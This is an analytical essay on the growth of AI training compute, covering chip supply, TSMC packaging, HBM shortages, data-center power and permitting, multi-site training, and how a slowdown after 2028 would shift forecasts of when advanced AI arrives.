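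Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. All these figures count chips sold rather than chips running, and most are uncertain by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

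### Why price-performance rises in steps

Price-performance has improved an average of 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but most of that gain is recent. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year, according to Epoch AI. A chip's price hardly falls while it is on sale. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so buyers gained little until they could switch to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending on AI chips in late 2024 and 79% a year later. The newest of them, the GB300, delivers 2.3 times as much computing speed per dollar as an H100.

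The data contain only one full change of generation, so the rate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. The next step should come when Rubin makes up most of Nvidia's sales.

Lower seller margins could add a one-time gain in compute per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computing speed per dollar as the GB300. Part of that gap is margin, because Google pays only its manufacturing partners, while GB300 buyers also pay Nvidia's profit. But chips are only part of a data center's cost. Nesov cites SemiAnalysis figures that put a gigawatt site at about $50 billion, of which $22 billion goes to Nvidia. One respondent to his 2025 essay expected shrinking margins to eventually cut the price of Nvidia's chips to a quarter. A gigawatt site would then cost about $33.5 billion, and a dollar would buy 1.5 times as much compute, which equals one year of progress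 at the recent rate.

### Wafers

An AI chip starts with a silicon wafer, on which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies that do the arithmetic. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC joins memory and logic in one package. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited AI chip production more than wafers did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and other products, without waiting for new factories.

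That reserve won't last long. If each year the AI compute sold grows 2.5 times and chips become 1.35 times as fast per unit of area, the rate in Dean's forecast, AI chips will need 1.85 times as much wafer area each year. The area they need would rise from 12% of the 2025 output to 41% in 2027 and 100% around the start of 2029. TSMC is adding capacity, so AI chips would take up all of its output later than that. Shilov (2026), in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, calls the expansion unprecedented.

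Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that capacity for TSMC's newest processes, 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre, was in short supply in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking the most. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, TSMC is considering raising advanced wafer prices by 5–10% for 2027, and customers who want more than their allocation could pay up to 25% more.

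TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so switching an existing line from phone chips to AI chips increases the supply of finished AI chips within months. A new line needs tools first, and a new factory takes years to build. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated.

### Packaging

TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, places the logic dies and memory side by side on a layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the table combines Epoch AI's figures up to 2025 with later estimates from Tom's Hardware, Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The growth column uses the midpoint of each range.

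| Year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 | 106,000–130,000 | 1.7x |
| 2027, planned | 200,000–227,000 | 1.8x |
| 2028, planned | 260,000 | 1.2x |

TSMC can still raise the 2028 figure by ordering more packaging tools in 2027, because the tools take about eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months previously. Testing may be harder to speed up, because a Rubin chip could take up to seven times as long to test as an H100-generation chip.

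Under the current plan for packaging capacity, the trend of 2.5 times more compute a year can continue through 2028 in FP8, but probably not in BF16. Packaging capacity rises 2.2-fold from 2026 to 2028, and by Nesov's figures, a Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell chip in FP8. If a Rubin chip takes up no more room on the packaging wafer, the added capacity and a complete switch from Blackwell to Rubin would together raise the FP8 compute sold by a factor of 7.7 in two years, or 2.8 a year. In BF16, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, so the same plan gives growth of 1.9 times a year.

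Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July. The shortage looks smaller for 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC's customers will need about 180,000 wafers a month that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily during the year, it will average about 166,000 wafers a month. The real shortage may be larger, because the forecast may leave out orders that customers know TSMC can't fill.

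Other companies are taking on some of the packaging. DIGITIMES expects the packaging firms ASE and Amkor to process 466,000 similar wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026. Most of the increase comes from server processors, and packaging them elsewhere frees space at TSMC for AI chips. Amazon plans to use Intel's packaging for some of its Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for its TPU v9 a year later.

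### High-bandwidth memory

An HBM stack consists of 8 to 12 memory dies on top of one another. The dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Epoch AI thinks HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025.

The shortage has since worsened. On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that long-term contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that the company counts volumes still under negotiation toward the rest. 董 reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* that customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can supply. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company expects the shortage to last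 until 2030.

SK Hynix has an interest in warning of a long shortage, since the prospect of one pushes customers into long contracts and reassures shareholders. Customers who ask several suppliers for the same memory also inflate the demand each supplier sees. But the contracts include deposits, which buyers would be unlikely to pay if they expected memory to become plentiful soon.

The company's building plans are more cautious than its forecast. Its M15X factory will reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The company is also bringing forward construction of new factories at Yongin and Cheongju, but *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that it will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Memory makers have good reason to hold back, because a factory that opens after a boom can lose money for years.

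SK Hynix also warned that more factories won't necessarily increase supply, because HBM takes more production resources than ordinary memory. It expects the industry to be able to meet about 25% more DRAM demand in 2027. HBM output would have to grow almost 50% a year until 2028 to fill TSMC's planned packages with as much memory per chip as now. HBM makers can do this only by taking capacity from memory for phones, computers and cars.

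Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. SK Hynix said some customers were moving from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones, and media reports named Nvidia as one of them. The same number of dies then makes 50% more stacks. A 12-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes, and an 8-layer stack holds 24. The next version, HBM4E, would use higher-capacity dies that raise an 8-layer stack to 32 gigabytes.

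Shortages also raise prices. SK Hynix kept 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* reports that the bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027 and estimates that memory accounts for about a third of AI data center spending. If all that memory doubled in price, a data center would cost about a third more, which would cancel almost three quarters of a year's gain in price-performance. HBM is only part of that memory, but ordinary DRAM has also become much more expensive.

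### Why memory limits the size of a model

A lab may be able to train a model it can't serve at an acceptable speed. In training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once. When it answers a user, it has to produce tokens one at a time, and the chips read the model's parameters from memory for each one. This is true even of mixture-of-experts models, because the chips handle many users' requests together, and together those requests use almost all the parameters.

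Handling more requests at once lowers the cost per user, because more users share each memory read, but makes each of them wait longer. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) models this trade-off between cost and speed, including the limits from memory and the network between chips.

The model that Nesov projects for 2028 has 240 trillion parameters in total, which take up 120 terabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, links 72 Rubin chips closely enough for them to work almost as one, with about 20 terabytes of HBM between them. Nesov reserves half of that memory for the parameters and half for users' conversations, so the model needs 12 racks. Each rack holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next.

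Reading a full 36-gigabyte stack at 2.75 terabytes per second takes 13 milliseconds, and a rack reads all its stacks at the same time. The parameters fill half of each stack, so they take 6.5 milliseconds per rack. Reading the stored conversations adds another 6.5 milliseconds over the whole chain of racks. For N racks, one pass through the model therefore takes:

time per pass = 6.5 milliseconds × (N + 1)

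With 12 racks, a pass takes about 85 milliseconds. Nesov assumes that each pass yields three tokens, because a method that uses less compute can guess the next few tokens and the large model can check them together. The user then gets at most 35 tokens per second. Nesov's target of 80 tokens per second requires a pass of at most 37.5 milliseconds, which allows four racks and a model of about 83 trillion parameters.

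Nvidia's planned larger rack, Kyber, would solve the problem. With Rubin Ultra chips, it would hold about 110 terabytes, so three racks would be enough. A pass would take 26 milliseconds, which gives up to 115 tokens per second. Nesov's schedule assumes that developers will have plenty of Kyber racks in 2028. However, a reader replied that, according to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia had delayed Kyber again and would not ship it with Rubin Ultra.

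If that secondhand report is right, developers can still do the 2028 run, but they have to train a less sparse model. Nesov's model has 30 total parameters for every active one. With a ratio of eight, his method gives 9.4 trillion active parameters and 75 trillion in total, which fits in four Oberon racks. By his estimates, the lower ratio roughly halves the effective compute. At the growth rate in his schedule, that is a setback of about six months. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a less sparse model needs less data, and data is already scarce.

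The limit is also less strict than this calculation suggests. DeepSeek served V3 on groups of 320 chips across 40 servers, so a model doesn't have to fit within a few closely linked systems. Nesov doubts that this would work well for the largest models, because the servers have to exchange data twice in every layer. In a model with 100 layers, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds per exchange would add 20 milliseconds to every pass, more than half the time available at 80 tokens per second.

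### How Google's TPUs change the picture

Google links far more chips together than Nvidia does. By Nesov's figures, 256 of Google's Ironwood chips (TPU v7) have 50 terabytes of HBM in total, and Google can link up to 9,216 of these chips. The 240-trillion-parameter model would need about 1,200 chips if half their memory were used for parameters. Google and Anthropic could therefore serve models of this size before Kyber arrives, if the links between so many chips are fast enough.

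In late 2025, Nesov expected this to put OpenAI at a disadvantage until 2028 or 2029. His newer figures are more favorable to Nvidia for 2026. The 10-trillion-parameter model he projects for that year takes up 5 terabytes and fits in a single Blackwell rack. A long delay to Kyber would bring the problem back for 2028 models, unless OpenAI rented enough TPUs or used another large system.

The larger racks also partly make up for slow progress in memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data center chips has doubled every 1.43 years since the mid-2000s, but their memory size and bandwidth have doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, speed would rise about 130-fold over a decade and memory only about eightfold. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory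 and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in the latest year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Whether spending will speed up chip progress

A reader of Nesov's 2025 essay argued that chip progress depends on research budgets, in which case the AI boom should speed it up. Nesov replied that chip advances take many years, so the effects of the spending since 2022 may not have appeared yet. He thought the spending might help in the 2030s, but saw no clear sign that rapid growth in sales had sped up progress so far.

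Optimists can point to performance per dollar, which has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. That is faster than the long-run trend, in which it grew about 1.32-fold a year, doubling roughly every 2.5 years. But the recent period is short and includes the whole switch to Blackwell, so it may overstate the sustainable rate.

Another participant in the discussion attributed a factor of about 1.25 in the yearly 1.35-fold improvement per unit of chip area to denser transistors, and only about 1.1 to Nvidia's designs. Denser transistors need new manufacturing processes, which are slow to develop. Better designs can arrive sooner, but if their contribution rose from 1.1 to 1.2 a year, chips after three years would be only 30% faster than at the old rate. Gains from smaller number formats are also running out, since chips already use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

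Even the 2031 model in Nesov's schedule trains on Feynman chips, which he expects to go on sale in 2028. A new manufacturing process whose research is first funded in 2026 would probably come too late for those chips. Before 2030, extra spending is much more likely to increase the number of chips, by paying for more packaging tools and memory production, than to make each chip much better than Nvidia already plans.

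## Whether power and buildings can arrive in time

The new chips will also need a lot of power. In Nesov's schedule, the main pretraining run uses 1 gigawatt for the 2027 model, 3 gigawatts for the 2028 model and 5 gigawatts for the 2029 model, and a leading company has about 10 gigawatts in total by the end of 2027. Epoch AI expects the power demand of the largest runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year and reach 4–16 gigawatts by 2030, a range that includes Nesov's 7 gigawatts for that year.

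### The need compared with American supply

American power plants can generate about 1,200 gigawatts at full output and produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, according to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. A company that used 10 gigawatts around the clock would take about 2% of that average, so the strain on the country's supply comes from all the AI data centers together, not from any single company.

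The world's AI data centers had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, which suggests a US capacity of roughly 22 gigawatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, extrapolates US AI power demand to 100 gigawatts by 2030. For comparison, all of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

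Going from 22 to 100 gigawatts in five years would take about 16 gigawatts of new supply a year. The United States added 29 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember that Azhar cites, and in the 2000s it added 25 gigawatts a year of gas plants alone. The country has built at this pace before, but data centers would need more than half of what it added in 2023. The comparison also overstates the available supply, because capacity figures count a solar farm at its midday output, while a data center draws power day and night.

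Demand could also grow faster than that. Ostrovsky says data centers' power requirements have roughly doubled every year, and at that pace US sites would pass 100 gigawatts in early 2028. They would then need about 36 gigawatts of new supply a year, more than the whole country added in 2023. In past decades the US has met faster percentage growth in electricity demand, but the consultant Rob Gramlich told Axios (2026) that the load is now far larger than in the 1970s and 1980s, so the same percentage requires many more power plants.

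China has much more room to power new data centers. It added 355 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2023, by Ember's count. Anthropic, which wants the US government to lease federal land for data centers and speed up environmental reviews, says China added over 400 gigawatts in a single year, compared with several dozen in the United States.

### Ways to get the power

Connecting to the grid is the usual way to get power, and often the slowest. Before a grid operator connects a new site or power plant, it has to study how the connection will affect power flows and whether the grid needs upgrades. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median wait to connect a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a wait of more than 55 months for requests above 200 megawatts, and S&P Global reports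 queues of six years or more in key markets.

Upgrades add further delays. A new transmission line takes about ten years. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers, which convert electricity between voltages, now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. The largest AI sites have done better, perhaps because their owners can pay more and choose locations early.

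Concentrating demand at a single site makes the power harder to supply. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some locations could support 1 gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would be difficult. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6 or 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities are also wary of building for one huge customer that might go bankrupt.

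Developers can avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. Turbines helped xAI bring a 140-megawatt data center in Memphis online in 122 days. Such turbines can pollute the surrounding area. Ostrovsky cites an analysis that found a sharp rise near the Memphis site in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease. Larger sites also need a large gas pipeline. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 gigawatt of off-grid power, and most developers saw on-site generation as a stopgap until they could connect to the grid. Turbines may also be scarce. According to one 2025 estimate, manufacturers were sold out for more than six years.

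Solar farms take less than two years to build, but they need backup at night. Current battery systems can supply power for only a few hours, so they can help a data center through the evening peak but not through several cloudy days.

Developers can also build data centers beside power plants with spare capacity. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, runs only at peak demand and produces 2% of what it could in a year, which leaves about 800 megawatts free most of the time. But the owners of many large plants have already sold their output under long contracts, and neighbours may object to losing that power. When Amazon arranged to buy up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data center, two utilities challenged the deal and asked for a cap of 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs.

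Grid operators have to build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data center that cuts its use in those hours needs much less new supply. Epoch AI cites a study by Norris and colleagues that found the existing US grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they gave up 0.25% of their yearly energy use. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a figure of roughly 100 gigawatts from a Duke University report on the same idea. Giving up 0.25% of a year's energy is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours. Even if all 22 hours fell within one 90-day training run, the run would lose about 1% of its time.

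These numbers are large for such a small sacrifice, but Ostrovsky remarks that data centers would already be reducing their power on request if it were easy. Operators would have to do this across hundreds of thousands of chips without crashing the training run. The national total is also a poor guide to the power available at a particular location, where the local lines may be full even if the region has power to spare.

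### Texas closes its queue

Texas has the fastest-growing data center market in the country. By August 2026, ERCOT, the operator of the state's main grid, had received requests to supply more than 1,800 projects, mostly data centers, with a total of 474 gigawatts. The state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

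On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue and a halt to new connections until the audit was finished. The same day, ERCOT stopped approving power for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT also postponed Batch Zero, a study of how much power it could allocate to a first group of projects. On 21 September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centers.

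State regulators began issuing permits to build again in mid-November, but projects also need a grid connection, and by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. A widely shared story nonetheless treated the permits as the end of the whole freeze. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

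The pause may continue after the audit ends. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost his re-election bid on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws. That could extend the pause well into 2027. Sites that already have power can keep running, so a long pause would set back the 2028 and 2029 models more than the 2027 one.

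Much of the queue was never likely to become real demand. In September, ERCOT excluded projects totalling 302 gigawatts from Batch Zero. The 66 gigawatts it provisionally put in its top tier still equal almost three quarters of the state's record peak. Regulators have proposed a standard contract requiring large users to pay the full cost of their connection facilities, and National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules that would return only 20% of a withdrawing project's remaining deposit. Such rules could shorten the queue by making speculative requests expensive.

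Other places have restricted new sites. New York began a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, and the utility AEP Ohio has paused all new data center connections. The Texas order exempts data centers that generate power on site, which gives developers another reason to choose gas turbines.

### How construction times could slow spending

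Epoch AI's essay on why compute scaling will slow down predicts that investors will wait for the results of each step in scaling before they pay for the next. It includes a model that estimates the lead time at each level of investment, from planning a project to releasing the AI model it produces.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
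| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A factory upgrade takes about two years because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and reduce the number of faulty chips. Construction alone takes around three years for a new factory, and permits can add more. US federal environmental reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

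Epoch AI concludes that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute investment. It applies this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2 times a year. At that rate, the stock would reach $1 trillion around 2030:

ln(1,000/15) / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

With the longer lead times, growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion would take until about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5 times a year. That increase is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so an extra year per tenfold increase would add less than two years if it applied only once. The total delay is five years because the waits accumulate from one step to the next.

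OpenAI's spending has not slowed as the model predicts. Epoch AI put OpenAI's yearly compute spending at about $13 billion in mid-2025, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Investors have also committed money long before they could see returns, as the lenders behind Anthropic's chips did. Both facts are evidence against the assumption that each step has to wait for the last one to pay off. They are weaker evidence about the longest delays in the table, because no lab has yet reached the scale at which it would have to pay for new chip factories. Epoch AI itself allows that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, and that developers could apply for permits before they have funding.

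Single training runs could still grow faster than a company's stock of compute, because the company can give each run a larger share. If the stock grows 2.2 times a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the run's share has to rise 2.3 times a year. A run that took 12% of the company's compute would then take 62% after two years, and a third year of growth would require more compute than the company had. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that fivefold growth could last another one to two years after spending slows. The 2.2 figure is for spending and leaves out improvements in chips. With better chips, the same increase in share would take almost four years. In either case, customers and researchers would have to give up a lot of compute.

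### What the two-year building time measures

Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build. This is near the bottom of the 2–3 year range in its lead-time table, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.1 years run from when land clearing or construction becomes visible to when the whole facility, including its cooling, can draw 1 gigawatt. They exclude the search for land and power, the permits needed before construction, and the months of training afterwards. A company that needs six months to prepare a site and six months to train and test a model would wait about three years from plan to product.

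The sample also favours quick projects. A site that spends years in a grid queue doesn't enter the data until someone clears the land, and a site that never reaches a gigawatt has no completion date. Epoch AI often has to estimate when a building began operating, and by default assumes it was 150 days after the roof was finished.

Even so, recent experience suggests that the lead-time essay somewhat overestimated how long buildings take. It projected that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Ostrovsky gives early 2028 for a first phase of 1.7 gigawatts. Meta could miss that date, but even a year's delay would leave the site ahead of the essay's estimate.

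### Training one model at several sites

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. In Nesov's schedule, the main training run's power triples between the 2027 and 2028 models, so a developer would have to split the 2028 run between sites.

In the simplest method, data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model. In each training step, the sites divide a large batch of text in proportion to their computing capacity, and each computes gradients from its portion. They then exchange the gradients, combine them, and apply the same update to every copy. No site can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so a slow network leaves chips idle.

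Epoch AI analyzed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. It would require about 5e28 FLOP and take 100 days at 30% utilization.

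Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, so the calculation begins with the largest useful batch, which Epoch AI put at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from smaller experiments:

2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

A 100-day training run leaves 4.8 seconds per step. Epoch AI wanted the exchange of gradients between sites to add no more than 5%, or about a quarter of a second. Light crosses the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance uses little of that time. The amount of data is the larger constraint, because each of the 72 trillion parameters has a two-byte gradient. Sending the gradients in time requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

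Nesov's estimate for a 2-gigawatt run was 240 terabits per second, 25 times lower than Epoch AI's. The difference comes almost entirely from timing. Epoch AI assumes that the chips wait while the network sends all the data in about 0.2 seconds. Sending the same data over the full 4.8 seconds, while the chips kept working, would also take about 240 terabits per second.

Even the faster network is cheap relative to the data centers. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips. It would be harder to get permission to lay cable across many states, find builders for 23 sites at once, and keep the training run going when a site or link fails. The batch-size limit is an extrapolation, and if it were ten times lower, the sites would have to exchange gradients ten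 times as often.

Developers have already split training between sites on a smaller scale. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra at several data centers, and it divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. These examples show that the method works, but none involved 10 gigawatts or a ring of 23 sites. Reinforcement learning should be easier to distribute than pretraining, because separate sites can generate the model's attempts with much less communication.

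Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and link them only when they have to. Being able to link sites still eases the power constraint considerably, because a company that needs 5 gigawatts can look for five places with 1 gigawatt each.

### An early forecast that power would stop the growth

An April 2024 forecast gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips used for the leading training runs would slow sharply right after GPT-5. It assumed that GPT-5 would use 250,000 chips, ten times as many as GPT-4, and draw about 250 megawatts. Another tenfold increase would require 2.5 gigawatts. No site of that size existed, and the forecast assumed that building one might take four years, which would slow growth in the number of chips to 1.8 times a year.

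GPT-5 was a poor test of the forecast, because OpenAI chose a smaller run for reasons that had little to do with the national power supply. The run that the forecast described probably came in 2026, when a leading pretraining run drew 300 megawatts by Nesov's estimate. He expects the next tenfold increase in power by the 2028 model, after two years instead of four. The forecast was therefore too pessimistic about how soon companies would build gigawatt sites, but nobody has yet completed the 3-gigawatt run that would settle the question. The forecaster later accepted that the claim was probably wrong, because training across several data centers would get around the limit.

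### Whether power is the limit or only an expense

Hazy Research's *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025) argues that the United States is "energy-bound" and China "compute-bound". A country needs both chips and the power to run them, so chips it can't power add no usable computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that his company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI also forecast in 2024 that power would be the tightest constraint through 2030.

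Power costs little compared with the equipment that uses it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt to build and 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour to run. At those rates, one gigawatt of generation would cost about $0.9 billion to build and $2 billion to run for five years, while a gigawatt data center costs about $50 billion. Even if power cost three times as much, it would add only about 17% to the data center's cost.

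Epoch AI's own calculation is less favourable because it includes carbon capture and a generous profit for the power company. Power costs about 20% as much as the chips in this calculation, rising to 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper per unit of computing faster than their energy efficiency is improving. For a company with a fixed budget, this rise would mean 14% less compute, or about six weeks of growth if compute grows fourfold a year.

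The price of power won't stop a developer who can afford the chips. Epoch AI has moved towards this view, arguing in a December 2025 essay that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky agrees that supply will probably follow demand, because anyone willing to pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

A developer can't buy a transmission line that takes ten years to build, or a permit that a state refuses to issue. Money helps mainly by paying for alternatives, such as on-site turbines, spare capacity at existing power plants, and fiber links between smaller sites. With these alternatives, power and buildings are more likely to delay the growth of training compute than to cap it through about 2028. A delay can still matter, since six months is enough to halve the size of the training run a company can do by a given date.

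Training runs in 2030 and 2031 depend more on new power plants. Epoch AI estimated that a rapid expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build, and that adding more than about 100 gigawatts would require an unprecedented effort. Power companies and developers would have to make many of those decisions in 2026 and 2027, before anyone knows how valuable the first gigawatt-scale runs are.

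## What slower compute growth would do to arrival dates

Chips, money and power could each slow the growth of training compute between 2028 and 2031. A compute projection doesn't give an arrival date for AI that can do most human intellectual work, because nobody knows how much compute that would take. But the chance of reaching the required amount in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude training compute grows by that year.

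### A chance for each order of magnitude

Suppose a forecaster thinks that each tenfold increase in training compute has a 10% chance of being the one that suffices, given that the earlier ones didn't. The 10% is only an illustration. If compute grows by a factor of g in a year, developers cover log₁₀ g orders of magnitude, and the chance of success that year is:

1 − 0.9^(log₁₀ g)

In Nesov's schedule, training compute grows by a factor of 3.9 (0.59 orders of magnitude) a year until 2028, which makes the yearly chance of arrival about 6%. Once spending stops rising, he expects compute to grow by a factor of only 1.4 (0.15 orders of magnitude) a year, which lowers the chance to 1.5%.

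The table compares three forecasts that start at the beginning of 2027. The third doesn't use compute and gives every year the same 2.2% chance of arrival, which makes it match the second in 2040.

| Forecast | Chance of arrival by end of 2028 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 3.9x a year throughout | 12% | 58% | 88% |
| Compute grows 3.9x a year to 2028, then 1.4x | 12% | 27% | 46% |
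| Same chance every year | 4% | 27% | 53% |

The forecaster who expects a slowdown thinks arrival by 2028 is almost three times as likely as the forecaster who treats all years alike does, but also thinks it more likely that such AI will still not exist in 2060. Developers make a lot of progress while compute grows fast, and if that isn't enough, the remaining progress takes far longer. Someone who extrapolates the fast growth indefinitely gets the chance of early arrival right but leaves out most of the possible delay.

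Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses this reasoning in his 2025 case for AGI by 2030, updated in October 2026 as *Will we have AGI by 2030?* He defines AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. In his account, the computing power available for AI now triples every year, but this growth will probably slow after 2028. From 2029, ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, may be able to support only 20% more chip production each year. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, compute will grow by only about 50% a year.

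Todd also expects a shortage of researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025, and an industry that has to double its research workforce every one to three years will eventually run out of talented people. If growth in both compute and researchers slows dramatically, he thinks progress that used to take two years could take five to seven. Either AI becomes good enough by about 2028–2032 to fund and help carry out its own development, or progress slows.

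He gives very rough odds of 40% that AI with transformative effects arrives in the next few years, 30% that it arrives later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else, and says these could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. He also puts growth in effective compute at 12-fold a year. If "the next few years" means three, his 40% implies a chance of about 15% per order of magnitude of effective compute.

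The expected slowdown doesn't justify that figure. A forecaster who agrees with Todd about compute but gives each order of magnitude a 3% chance gets only 9% over the same three years. Todd's optimism rests on a separate argument that current trends already lead to something transformative. For example, the leading models can do three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a month of work in 2028.

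### Whether the chances are even

Giving each order of magnitude the same chance expresses ignorance when the requirement could lie almost anywhere. Cotra's anchors provide a rough check on the 10% figure. She gave the neural network anchors 65%, which comes to 13% per order of magnitude if spread evenly over the five between their central estimates. Her actual distributions were wider, so the true figure is lower and close to 10%.

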